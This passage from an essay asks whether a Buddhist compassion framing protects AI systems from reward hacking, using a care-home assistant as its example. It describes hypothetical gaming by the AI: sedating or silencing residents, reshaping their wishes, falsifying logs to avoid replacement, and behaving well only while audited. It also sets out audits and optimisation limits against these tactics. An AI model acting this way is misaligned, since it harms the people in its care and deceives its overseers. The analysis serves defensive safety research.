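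Anderson and colleagues recommend using the two questionnaires to evaluate systems in studies, and would turn follow-ups into training signals only after validation. A questionnaire that never feeds into the reward gives the system no direct incentive to influence the answers. As another protection, the user decides in advance to accept being challenged and can change her mind later, so neither her earlier nor her later self has complete control. That suits an adult who can close the application, but a resident with dementia may not remember choosing the mode or know that she can leave it.

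## Whether a compassion framing adds protection

A compassion framing gives a system something to care about, rather than something to raise or lower like the objectives described so far. This could help only if it changes the target (the state of affairs the system tries to bring about), the signal (the evidence on which developers train and score the system), or the means the system is permitted to use.

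### Removing the cause

In the *Abhayarājakumāra Sutta*, a discourse in the Pali canon of Theravada Buddhism, the Buddha asks Prince Abhaya what he would do if the baby on his lap put a stick or a pebble in its mouth. The prince replies that he would take it out even if this drew blood, because he has compassion for the child. The Buddha explains that he speaks out of the same compassion, saying only what is true and beneficial, at the right time, whether or not his listeners like it.

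A distress rating taken at that moment would count against the prince, since the baby is now bleeding and presumably crying. He accepts more distress in order to remove the danger. An assistant with the same aim would send for the dentist even if the appointment upset the woman, and it would not tell her falsely that her X-ray was clear. Compassion of this kind changes the assistant's goal, and the standard for speech limits how it can pursue that goal, but the training signal stays the same. If the operator still trains the assistant on the evening's ratings, sending for the dentist earns less reward than a comforting lie.

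### Three kinds of dukkha

Compassion may have another advantage because dukkha covers more than pain. In the *Dukkha Sutta*, the monk Sāriputta lists three kinds, which the fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa explains in the *Visuddhimagga* (*The Path of Purification*). The first is painful feeling. The second is pleasant feeling, because it hurts when it ends. The third is neutral feeling and everything else that depends on causes, because such things constantly arise and pass away.

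| Kind of dukkha | In the care home | Does a distress scale detect it? | Does deep sedation end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | The abscess hurts | Partly | Perhaps, until she wakes |
| Change | Her daughter's visit ends | Only if she shows that she is upset | Only by taking away the visit too |
| Conditioned existence | Her body ages whatever she does | No | No |

A resident whom the assistant has sedated is therefore not free of dukkha, even if she feels nothing. In the *Brahmajāla Sutta* the Buddha describes gods who have no perception and who fall from that state as soon as a perception arises. He doesn't count their condition as liberation. Lay Buddhists also undertake a precept against intoxicants that lead to heedlessness. The tradition still allows medicine, and the monastic code lets a sick monk take oil mixed with a little alcohol if nobody could see, smell or taste the alcohol.

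The dreamless sleep counts as a failure if the target is all three kinds of dukkha, but not on a pain scale. However, no instrument measures all three. A developer who adopts them as the target but keeps the pain rating as the signal only widens the gap between the goal and its proxy.

The protection against sedation also depends partly on a belief in rebirth, which many developers would leave out. In these texts, neither death nor unconsciousness ends dukkha, because rebirth follows. Without rebirth, permanent unconsciousness ends all three kinds of dukkha at once, so the argument for painlessly destroying the world again applies to a secular version of the wish.

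Buddhist monastic law rules out that conclusion in a different way. The Vinaya, the canon's code for monks and nuns, records a case in which monks, out of compassion, praised death to a sick companion, who then died. The Buddha ruled that they had committed one of the gravest offences, punishable by expulsion. In the story behind the rule, a man named Migalaṇḍika kills monks who had come to loathe their own bodies. He is full of remorse until a spirit, a follower of Māra, congratulates him on carrying across those who had not yet crossed. Given this compassion framing for murder, he goes back to killing.

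The rule forbids the killing whatever the motive, so it changes the permitted means. A developer can copy it without believing in rebirth.

### Near enemies

Buddhaghosa also describes states that people mistake for compassion. He gives each of four attitudes a far enemy, which is its opposite, and a near enemy, which resembles it. Compassion's far enemy is cruelty. Its near enemy is grief, because a grieving person also sees someone's misfortune. The near enemy of equanimity is the indifference of a person who doesn't understand what is happening.

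Sullberg lists the near enemies of compassion in humans in looser, modern terms (pity, sentimentality and instrumental empathy) and matches near enemies to failures in AI. A system may optimize for one outcome, such as an engagement metric, and game it. It may take only some beings into account, or it may fail to detect who is suffering, as GPT-4o did when it encouraged delusional users.

Psychologists have found a difference much like the one between compassion and grief. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a woman, "Elaine", who seemed to be getting electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. Some students believed that Elaine was very like them, which was meant to make them feel more for her, while the others believed she was unlike them.

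| | Free to leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% helped | 82% helped |

Students in the first row mostly helped when helping was the only way to stop watching, though the percentages are rough because each group had 11 students. An AI system that treats other people's distress signals as its own error, as in F_care, can satisfy its objective by ending the signal, much as those students could stop watching by leaving.

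A list of compassion's near enemies clarifies the target, but it doesn't change the signal the AI optimizes or the means available to it. The list is useful in practice for suggesting tests. Batson gave people an easy way to escape and observed who helped anyway. A developer can similarly make it easy for an AI to silence reports of suffering, then see whether it relieves the suffering instead.

### Wisdom and loosely held goals

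In their 2025 proposal for contemplative AI, Laukkonen and colleagues combine compassion with wisdom. They warn against "dumb compassion", the urge to help without understanding what causes the distress. Wisdom, in their account, includes watching for goals that have taken over the system's reasoning and treating every goal as provisional. Their example of what can go wrong is a climber so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber.

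They also propose that benevolent goals cover many time scales, so that a system can accept suffering that serves a later good, as parents do when raising a child. This changes the target, and it helps with the toothache because a longer time scale includes the weeks when the abscess gets worse. It doesn't help against slow manipulation, because a system that plans further ahead can have more incentive to change what people want, as Carroll and colleagues showed.

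Laukkonen and colleagues represent holding goals loosely by raising the system's prior, p(s), to a power α. In active inference, goals are priors too, so a lower α weakens them. This makes the assistant less fixated on low scores, but it also weakens any safeguard built into the prior. Suppose a developer has guarded against the dark room by making the assistant expect residents to be awake and active rather than asleep, at odds of 99 to 1. The odds fall to about 10 to 1 when α is 0.5, and to about 1.6 to 1 when α is 0.1.

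The wording of their sample charter has the same problem. One clause widens the permitted means by asking the system to treat all its directives as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". This is reasonable advice for a system with good judgement and an accurate signal, but the assistant in the care home gets a better score whenever it concludes that the context permits sedation. The Vinaya's rule against killing protects the sick monk because it applies regardless of context.

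### Relief through wanting less

Some Buddhist teachings could seem to support an AI system that takes the easiest route to reducing suffering. In his first sermon, the Buddha teaches that craving causes dukkha, or suffering, and that ending craving ends it. An assistant could conclude that it should help the resident who misses her daughter to want visits less, instead of arranging more of them. In the *Sallatha Sutta*, he compares pain to an arrow and distress about the pain to a second arrow, which a trained person avoids. The assistant could ease a resident's distress about an abscess and leave the abscess untreated.

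An example in the 2025 paper hints at how a model might apply such ideas. A user asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving, and the contemplative reply is that grasping increases suffering and that love sometimes means letting go. This is good advice for him but would be poor advice for a resident whose daughter would visit if somebody phoned her.

A third teaching is more troubling because a careless reader could take it as an argument for anaesthesia. In the *Nibbāna Sutta*, Sāriputta calls nirvana happiness. Another monk asks how there can be happiness where nothing is felt, and Sāriputta answers that the absence of feeling is itself the happiness.

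The canon and its commentaries limit all three. People have to let go for themselves. In the *Dhammapada*, the Buddha tells his listeners that they must make the effort, since Buddhas only point the way. Bodily needs come first. In the traditional commentary on the same work, a poor farmer arrives hungry after searching for a lost ox, and the Buddha has him fed before teaching. In the Vinaya, he washes a monk who has dysentery and tells the others to nurse their sick. A meditator reaches the state without feeling through long training and comes out of it again.

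These teachings limit how suffering may be reduced and in what order. The tooth must be treated first, and the resident must be left to decide what to stop wanting. If a model's training data covers Buddhist literature widely, it will include both these limits and the teachings about craving. Training the model on low distress ratings would reward whichever was easier to follow.

### Skilful means

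Mahayana Buddhism also has a doctrine of beneficial deception. "Skilful means" (*upāya*) covers adapting a teaching to the listener, which sometimes includes saying something untrue. In the third chapter of the *Lotus Sutra*, a rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He considers carrying them out, but the only door is narrow, and they ignore his shouted warning. So he promises them the goat, deer and ox carts they have always wanted. They run outside, and he gives each of them a much finer carriage. The Buddha asks Sāriputta whether the father lied. Sāriputta says he did not, and would not have lied even if he had given them nothing, because he saved their lives.

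Chapter 16 of the Lotus Sutra is closer to the care home example. A doctor's sons have drunk poison, and some are too confused to take the antidote. He leaves it with them, goes abroad and sends false word that he has died. Grief clears their minds, and they take the antidote.

In both stories the lie leads to the cure. The father's lie gets the children away from the fire, whereas an assistant that tells the woman her X-ray was clear leaves her in danger. The father also lies only after plainer methods fail. Asaṅga, a fourth-century philosopher traditionally credited with the *Bodhisattvabhūmi*, adds that a bodhisattva may lie to save others from death or mutilation but would not lie to save his own life. An assistant scored on distress can't easily meet such a condition, because every lie that calms a resident also improves its score.

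Modern scholars have suggested further limits. Damien Keown argues in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992) that the licence to break precepts belongs to very advanced bodhisattvas and isn't a model for ordinary conduct. Charles Goodman observes in a 2011 article that the parables show people who can't judge for themselves, such as small children and poisoned sons, while the sutra applies the lesson to normal adults. Residents with dementia resemble the people in the parables, so an assistant could most easily justify deceiving them.

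Other Mahayana authors are more permissive. Śāntideva, the eighth-century poet whom Laukkonen and colleagues cite throughout, writes in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* that a compassionate person may do even forbidden acts if they see that the acts will do good. So Buddhist compassion can narrow or widen the means an AI may use, depending on whether a developer chooses texts like the Vinaya or like this verse.

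### Compassion and five other aims

There are also simpler alternatives to compassion, such as preference satisfaction, which means giving people what they want, or honesty, respect for consent and harm avoidance, which are familiar from medicine. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose flourishing as the aim. Flourishing spans health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They argue that most alignment research only steers systems away from bad behaviour, which leaves a large range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They also argue that a good aim might draw systems away from faults such as sycophancy before anyone has to patch them.

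The existing approach has been compared to negative utilitarianism, since both concentrate on what is bad. By that comparison, a system told only to reduce suffering still has a negative aim, even if its developers call that aim compassion.

The table assumes that the system sincerely holds the aim. Whether training would produce such a system is a separate matter.

| Aim | Sedation | Silencing | Shaping reports | Tampering with the record |
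|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Opposed if dukkha means all three kinds; open if it means pain | Opposed, since the pain remains | Opposed if she still hurts; open if she minds less | Opposed only if the false record leads to worse care |
| Preference satisfaction | Opposed unless she wants it | Opposed if she wants treatment | Open, since new wishes may be easier to satisfy | Opposed if anyone wants a true record |
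| Flourishing | Opposed, since she loses her waking life | Opposed, since her health suffers | Mostly opposed, since health and relationships count too | Opposed only through its effects |
| Honesty | Open if the assistant reports it truthfully | Opposed when it deceives the carer | Opposed if it uses lies or flattery | Opposed |
| Respect for consent | Opposed without her agreement | Opposed if done to her without asking | Opposed if it bypasses her judgement | Opposed if the operator's consent counts |
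| Harm avoidance | Depends on whether lost waking life is a harm | Opposed if delay does damage | Weakly opposed | Opposed only if somebody is hurt |

Compassion protects best against silencing. A system that cares about the woman's abscess gains nothing by keeping her face still, whereas an honest system with no concern for her could leave her tooth untreated and report that accurately. Compassion protects least against tampering. If the assistant believes that a high average suffering score will make the operator replace it with a worse system, it could falsify the log for the residents' sake, which honesty directly forbids.

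Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, shows how such aims can work together without Buddhist ideas. Anthropic asks the model to care about users' long-term well-being. It also holds the model to a standard of honesty that rules out white lies, and tells it not to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning. Anthropic gives priority to not undermining human oversight, and lists a few actions that no argument can justify. It also tells the model that reporting a task as impossible is better than getting around a safeguard.

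The father in the *Lotus Sutra* would fail this standard of honesty, and so would an assistant that falsely told a resident her daughter came yesterday. Most of the protection comes from limits on how the model may reduce suffering, which hold even when it believes a lie would help. These limits make the constitution less flexible than Śāntideva's verse, and they may sometimes require the model to tell a truth that helps no one. That seems worth accepting for a system whose score can be gamed. But a model trained on a bad enough signal could learn to ignore the constitution as easily as it could ignore a vow.

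### The AILuminate test

The most direct evidence for contemplative framing comes from the pilot experiment in the 2025 paper by Laukkonen and colleagues. The experiment used 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm, defamation and privacy. GPT-4o answered each prompt as written and with six kinds of added instruction, then graded the answers from 0 to 100.

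| Added instruction | Mean score | Gain over no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Prior relaxation (list your biases first) | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality (self and other are not separate) | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| Emptiness, non-duality, mindfulness and care combined | 74.7 | 15.3 |

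The combined prompt has an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.96, meaning the gain is nearly as large as the spread of scores within each condition. This is large by the usual convention. Boundless care and non-duality scored almost the same, so the result doesn't show that compassion in particular caused the gain.

It also doesn't show that the answers became safer. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together made up 40% of the grade. If the overall scores followed the weights, a gain of 38 points on each of those three criteria would account for the whole 15.3 points, with no change in harmfulness, bias or any other criterion. The combined prompt also asks for compassion, care about harm and honesty about uncertainty, so it tells the model much of what the grader will look for.

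A control could have separated these explanations. The baseline prompt had no added text, so any long request to think carefully about ethics might have worked just as well. Testing a secular prompt of equal length, with a grader who judged only harm, would show how much the contemplative content contributes.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma tests

The 2025 paper also reports that contemplative prompts increased cooperation and joint reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an effect size above 7. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

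With language models, an effect size (d) as large as 7 partly reflects how consistently they answer. If cooperation rises from 40% to 90% and the standard deviation across repeated runs is 7 percentage points, d is about 7. If the standard deviation were 50 points, the same rise would give a d of 1.

In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, Shimo describes an informal replication by a software developer. Three small or inexpensive models each played 20 rounds against six fixed strategies, once with a contemplative prompt and once without.

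| Model | Cooperation without the prompt | With the prompt | Cohen's d (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.5% | 99.2% | 1.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 61.7% | 70.0% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 87.5% | 0.32 |

Shimo suggests that more capable models have less room to improve and are less easily swayed by a prompt. Testing three models with one run per condition can't establish either explanation, but it does show that the effect can vary a great deal between models.

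The most revealing match was against an opponent that always defects. Without the prompt, Qwen 2.5 soon defected too and lost by 19 points to 24. With the prompt, it cooperated in 19 of the 20 rounds and lost by 1 to 96. Shimo calls this blind compassion. Yet the joint reward rose from 43 to 97, so by that measure the model did better when it was exploited. The joint reward is a poor measure of compassion because it ignores who gets what, and an average distress rating has the same flaw.

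Buddhist content may also be unnecessary here. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 plain prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness in economic games. The altruism and cooperation prompts produced more cooperation than a neutral control did.

None of these experiments measures gaming. To detect it, researchers need a score that the system is trying to improve, a separate record of the outcome that matters, and an action that improves the score without improving the outcome. AILuminate tests how a model answers bad requests and doesn't reward it for lowering anyone's distress. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score is itself the outcome, and the players can't edit it. A model could do very well on both tests and still silence 86 residents to improve a distress score.

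### An experiment on framing

A better experiment would keep the reward signal and the training the same and change only the framing. Researchers could build a simulated care home that hides each resident's actual pain from the assistant, and reward the assistant only for lower logged ratings. The assistant could call a dentist, order a painkiller, sedate or reassure a resident, reschedule a rating, or correct the log. Treating the pain would work but would be harder than silencing the resident. The researchers would then train copies of one model under different standing instructions, using the same residents and the same number of training steps.

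| Standing instruction | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Lower the average rating | The baseline |
| The same, plus neutral text | The effect of a longer prompt |
| A charter about karuna and dukkha | The effect of the Buddhist framing |
| The same content in everyday words | Buddhist vocabulary from the idea of compassion |
| Rules on honesty and consent, with no mention of compassion | Limits on means from a change of target |

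The main result would be the gap between the fall in ratings and the fall in actual pain. Because sedation can lower both, the researchers would also have to count waking hours and sedations without consent. They should compare the copies when they have reached the same score, since a copy that has learned less will have gamed less whatever its instruction. Each instruction would need several training runs, because a thousand simulated days from one trained model all share that model's quirks.

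Varying how difficult silencing is would repeat Batson's test. If the compassionate copy treats residents only when silencing is difficult, its compassion resembles that of the students who helped because they couldn't leave.

If the compassion copies gamed less than both the baseline and the neutral-text copies throughout training, that would be some evidence that the framing helps. The evidence would be stronger if they also gamed less than the copies with rules on honesty and consent. If the difference disappeared during training, that would suggest that the framing affects only how the model starts out, and that the reward then overrides it. This seems the most likely result when gaming is highly rewarded, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained kept appealing to users' well-being while giving harmful advice.

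The researchers should also test the copies on unrelated tasks, because framing can affect what a model learns from cheating. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A compassion framing might have the opposite effect, because a model that learns to silence people while following a charter about compassion could also learn to ignore such charters.

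### Whether any failure could count against compassion

Advocates can answer every bad result by denying that the system was compassionate. They can say that a system that flatters people has only a near enemy of compassion, a trait that resembles it, and that one that sedates people lacks wisdom. With enough of these exceptions, the claim that compassion protects against gaming becomes true by definition and useless to a developer.

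Buddhist commentators have disagreed over much the same move. The Vinaya describes the monks who praised death as acting out of compassion, and still condemns what they did. Later Theravada commentators, as Rupert Gethin showed in a 2004 article, held that a mind in which compassion is present can't intentionally kill, so aversion must be present at the moment of the act, however kindly the killer feels otherwise. This may be right as psychology, but it is a weaker safeguard than the Vinaya's rule, because anyone sure of his own compassion can conclude that what he is doing can't be wrong.

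An advocate of compassionate AI can answer the charge that near enemies are excuses made after the fact by naming the signs of imitation before the experiment starts. Doctors can similarly separate diseases with similar symptoms because they know in advance which test will tell them apart. A compassionate assistant, for instance, should call the dentist even when silencing carries no penalty, and keep looking for the cause of pain after the ratings reach 0. If a system trained to be compassionate fails these tests, the method has failed, whether or not people call the system compassionate. Sullberg names the imitations but sets no such tests, so his version of the claim is still open to the charge.

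### Compassion without Buddhist practice

Some Buddhists object that the project is no longer Buddhist. One reader who commented on Sullberg's article argued that compassion is first an intention, which becomes a bodhisattva's attitude only when joined with insight into the nature of mind. The reader concluded that building artificial minds has "little or nothing to do with Dharma". A Buddhist teacher writing in the magazine Tricycle doubts that artificial compassion is possible, and thinks that redefining intelligence as care may be "too little too late". The same teacher warns against "wisdom washing", or using the language of wisdom to look altruistic, and asks whether vigilance about harm (*appamāda*) should be trained into machines or is a duty for the people who build and use them.

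Laukkonen and colleagues anticipated some of these objections in 2025. They argue that a system might act as an enlightened person would without experiencing enlightenment, and they cite mindfulness courses as proof that contemplative methods can work outside religion. They suggest independent certification, like the labels on organic food, to guard against companies that use compassion as branding.

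The reply about experience is good enough for the problem of gaming. A system that reliably called the dentist would relieve the woman's pain whether or not it felt anything, and one that felt deep compassion could still be working from a false log. The objection is stronger when it concerns practice. Monks cultivate compassion while living under a code with hundreds of rules, confessing their breaches to one another, and learning from teachers who can see how they behave. A developer who takes only the wish that beings be free of suffering changes the system's target but loses much of what limits how the system pursues it.

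### Paternalism

A system that aims at people's good can also override what they want. *Positive Alignment* faces this risk because it aims at flourishing, and Laukkonen, Krier and their colleagues warn that such a system may contain hidden moral assumptions, push users towards a narrow set of values and justify the pressure as benevolence. They also object to treating well-being as a single quantity to maximize.

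They answer that people should be free to choose a system that simply follows instructions, or to authorize one that helps them act on their longer-term goals. They call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. They say this isn't relativism, because a user can ask to be held to a standard she often fails to meet.

Sullberg instead holds that compassion, properly understood, responds to suffering as it arises and imposes no fixed picture of the good life. This works for plain pain, since almost everyone wants a toothache to stop. It works less well for the wider meanings of dukkha, even though their breadth protects residents from being sedated. If all conditioned existence is unsatisfactory, a resident who is happy with her crossword and her tea is still suffering, and a system that took this literally would have a reason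 to interfere with a life she likes.

Consent is the better of the two answers because it limits the means the system can use, however broadly the system defines suffering. It still requires a person who is able to consent and a system that doesn't influence their decision. Someone else has to authorize the guidance for the resident with dementia, and the assistant may be the one reporting to her daughter on how well the guidance is working.

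## Testing for gaming and limiting it

An operator who sees only the distress score that the assistant works to lower can't tell whether people are suffering less or the assistant is gaming the score. A daughter who hears about her mother's progress only from the assistant has the same problem. The operator needs evidence that the assistant doesn't produce and can't easily influence, and some of it has to date from before the assistant started working.

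### How to audit a claim of reduced suffering

An auditor who works for neither the operator nor the developer could proceed as follows.

1. Before the assistant starts, she lists all the residents. She follows everyone on the list to the end, including people who move out or die, so that the average can't improve just because the most distressed have gone.
2. She asks the residents which kinds of help they would accept, before the assistant has talked to any of them. Her questions cover painkillers that cause drowsiness, company from a machine, comforting untruths and sedation. If a resident can't answer, she asks whoever is entitled to speak for that person.
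3. She chooses several measures that nobody will use in training, and takes a first reading of each.
4. Some months later, outside interviewers talk to the residents at times the assistant didn't choose, with the assistant switched off.
5. She counts waking hours, activities and resolved causes of distress, using records that the assistant doesn't write.
6. She has the operator withdraw the assistant for a few weeks and watches what returns.

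The measures in step 3 stay useful only as long as nobody optimizes for them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the same idea to training language models. One model grades the answers during training, and every 20 steps a stronger model from a different family grades the same kind of answers purely as a check. The warning sign is a growing gap between the two models' scores, because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't make one set of scores rise while the other falls. Similarly, if carers in the home always rate distress a point lower than the interviewers do, the auditor can ignore the difference, but she should investigate if it grows to three points.

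An operator can spoil a held-out measure without training on it. If he tries ten versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the best interview results, part of that version's lead will come from luck or gaming. At least one measure should have no influence on which version he keeps.

A small sample can reveal a large error in the average score. If residents' answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 25 interviews has a standard error of 0.4, so a 3-point gap between the interviews and the score is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding a few mistreated people takes many more interviews. If the assistant manipulates only two of the 100 residents, the auditor must interview 78 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a home of this size, she may as well interview everyone who can answer and have outside observers watch those who can't.

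Withdrawal helps to identify what lowered the score.

| What lowered the score | What returns after the assistant stops |
|---|---|
| Altered or badly timed ratings | The score, almost at once, while interviews stay the same |
| Sedation | Waking hours, once a doctor reduces the drug, and distress if nobody treated its cause |
| Flattery or false reassurance | Distress, perhaps over weeks |
| Treatment of the cause | Nothing |
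| Lower expectations | Nothing at first |

Withdrawing the assistant can't show whether someone was cured or became resigned to their suffering, because both changes persist after the assistant is gone. Returning distress doesn't prove gaming, since arthritis hurts again when someone stops taking an effective painkiller. The auditor should therefore withdraw the assistant but leave prescribed treatment in place. Only a doctor should reduce a sedative dose, because suddenly stopping some sedatives is dangerous.

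### Three audits of the care home

Here are three invented results. In each case the distress score and the interviews both averaged 6 at the start.

| | Start | Audit A | Audit B | Audit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress score | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Independent interview | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Waking hours per day | 14 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Likely explanation | | Hidden distress | Sedation | Relief |

In audit A the score fell by 4 points and the interview ratings by 1, so residents' accounts support at most a quarter of the recorded improvement. Residents are awake as much as before, which makes sedation unlikely. The auditor should next find where distress drops out of the record. If carers' handwritten notes average 5 and the log averages 2, something changed the ratings between the notes and the log. If the notes also average 2, she should check when carers made their ratings and ask residents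 why they tell an outsider more than they tell the staff.

In audit B the interviews confirm the score, but residents have lost six waking hours a day. Combining distress and waking time into one number would hide this. Multiplying them gives 84 at the start (6 × 14), 16 in audit B (2 × 8) and 42 in audit C (3 × 14), so the sedated residents appear to be doing best. Averaging waking time can also hide differences between residents, since an average of eight hours could mean that everyone sleeps six hours more, or that half the residents live as before and the other half are awake for two hours a day.

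The auditor should check each resident's prescriptions for sedating drugs and compare them with what that resident agreed to beforehand. A few residents may be dying and have chosen sedation under the conditions that palliative doctors apply. A flu outbreak would also make residents sleep more, so she should compare the home with a similar one that doesn't have the assistant.

In audit C, the doctor's and dentist's records show that 60% of the causes are gone. The interviews match the score, residents are awake as much as before, and there is a good explanation for the fall. A buyer who compared only scores would still choose this assistant last, because its score is the worst of the three.

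The auditor can test that explanation. Suppose each resident had one main cause of distress. If treatment caused the fall, distress should have dropped mostly among the 60% whose cause is gone. They might now average 1 while the others remain at 6, which gives 3 overall. If both groups average 3, treatment doesn't explain the fall, and she should look for something that affected everybody, such as better food or constant reassurance.

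### Gaming that would pass

An assistant could produce the figures in audit C by treating the easy causes and teaching the remaining residents to expect less. Their interviews would be sincere, they would be awake all day, and withdrawal would not quickly undo the change. Offering them something they used to want, such as more visits, might reveal their lowered expectations. The assistant could also keep new causes off the list by persuading people that pain is normal at their age before anyone examines them.

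The interviews and the count of waking hours would not detect a drug that dulls a person's concern about everything without putting her to sleep. The activity record might show that she no longer goes to the garden, but many residents stop going for other reasons. These checks would also miss losses that nobody thought to record.

The hardest case is a system that behaves well during the audit and games the measure later. *Embedded Agency* observes that an adversary does not want to start manipulating until testing is over, and that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization may not appear until the optimization is powerful. Unannounced checks that continue for as long as the system is in use help with both problems, unless the system can recognise them.

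### Optimizing less hard

Developers can also make an assistant less likely to find ways of gaming the measure. One method is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what good carers ordinarily do, ranks those actions by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives a guarantee that the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from relying on the trusted distribution. Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much expected harm.

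In the earlier example, where one care plan in 1,000 blocks the camera, the result depends on q.

| Top share q | Chance of a plan that blocks the camera | Average real relief, compared with a random plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 points |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4 points |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

A sensible q keeps most of the benefit of searching, but the operator has to choose it without knowing how common such plans are. The risk also grows with each plan chosen. If each plan has a 1% chance of blocking the camera, an assistant that chooses 100 plans has a 63% chance of blocking it at least once. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

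A quantilizer gives little protection against harms that are already common. If 5% of carers' actions are needless sedation, a quantilizer with q at 10% may needlessly sedate people up to half the time. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and a home that used to sedate agitated residents can't get one from its own records.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the method on three simple simulated tasks, including a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three tasks, quantilizers outperformed systems that maximized the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation of human players, one quantilizer did substantially better in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also proves that the guarantee depends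 on any errors in the flawed score making outcomes look better than they are. A distress score does this when residents hide pain. But when a visit to the dentist upsets someone it will help, the score makes the visit look worse than it is, and the guarantee can fail.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it weakens all of a system's planning, good and bad. This is a serious objection for a company building general-purpose systems, but a care home with decent carers has less to lose from an assistant that stays close to what they do.

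### Penalties for departing from trusted care

A developer can instead let the assistant optimize but charge it for moving away from a trusted policy. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, derives a penalty from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. Its main theorem gives a minimum for the true improvement:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

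Each Δ is an improvement over the trusted policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the situations and actions produced by the new policy differ from those produced by the trusted one. Suppose r is 0.8 and the score improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true welfare improves by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

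The penalty helps against sedation because it covers situations as well as actions. If residents used to be asleep for 5% of the daytime and are now asleep for 50%, χ² is at least 4.3. With r at 0.8, the score would have to improve by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything.

The usual penalty in language-model training measures only how much a policy's actions differ from those of a trusted policy, and small differences in action can add up to a very different situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

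| Policy in the diabetes simulation | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Optimized for the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Best penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Best penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The wider penalty achieved about 86% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy. In a simulated pandemic, the best penalty of this kind achieved only about a fifth. Both results use the best setting of each penalty, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. An operator can't see the true reward, but could estimate r from independent interviews and use the theorem's setting. That setting grows as r falls, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that a weak proxy therefore keeps the system closer to the trusted policy. An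 assistant with a poor measure of distress would then do little harm, but also little good.

### Scores the assistant has no reason to influence

Penalties make tampering less attractive, but Everitt and colleagues look for designs that give an agent nothing to gain from it. One such design scores the agent by the standards its users would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the care home, the developer would define such a policy, perhaps one where the assistant only announces meals, and predict what the woman would then have wanted. The assistant would gain nothing by talking her out of seeing a dentist, because the prediction assumes that conversation never took place.

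The same feature makes the assistant ignore some good reasons for a change of mind. If the assistant truthfully tells her that a treatment has side effects and she decides against it, the prediction may still be that she wants it. Everitt and colleagues accept that such an agent may ignore real changes in what a person wants. They also propose an alternative called direct learning, in which the agent treats everything a person says as evidence about a fixed set of preferences. The assistant would then discount a statement it had pressured her into making, provided that the developer had correctly described how pressure affects what people say. Both designs still give the agent an incentive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as one way it might do so.

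One proposed remedy for false readings is a score that depends on the whole history of observations and actions. Such a score could withhold credit if recorded distress falls just after somebody turns the camera to the wall. The proposal includes a proof that a suitable score exists whenever some fixed way of acting would reliably achieve the goal, but a developer still has to find a score that recognises more than one form of good care. The evidence for the proposal consists of causal diagrams and small grid worlds.

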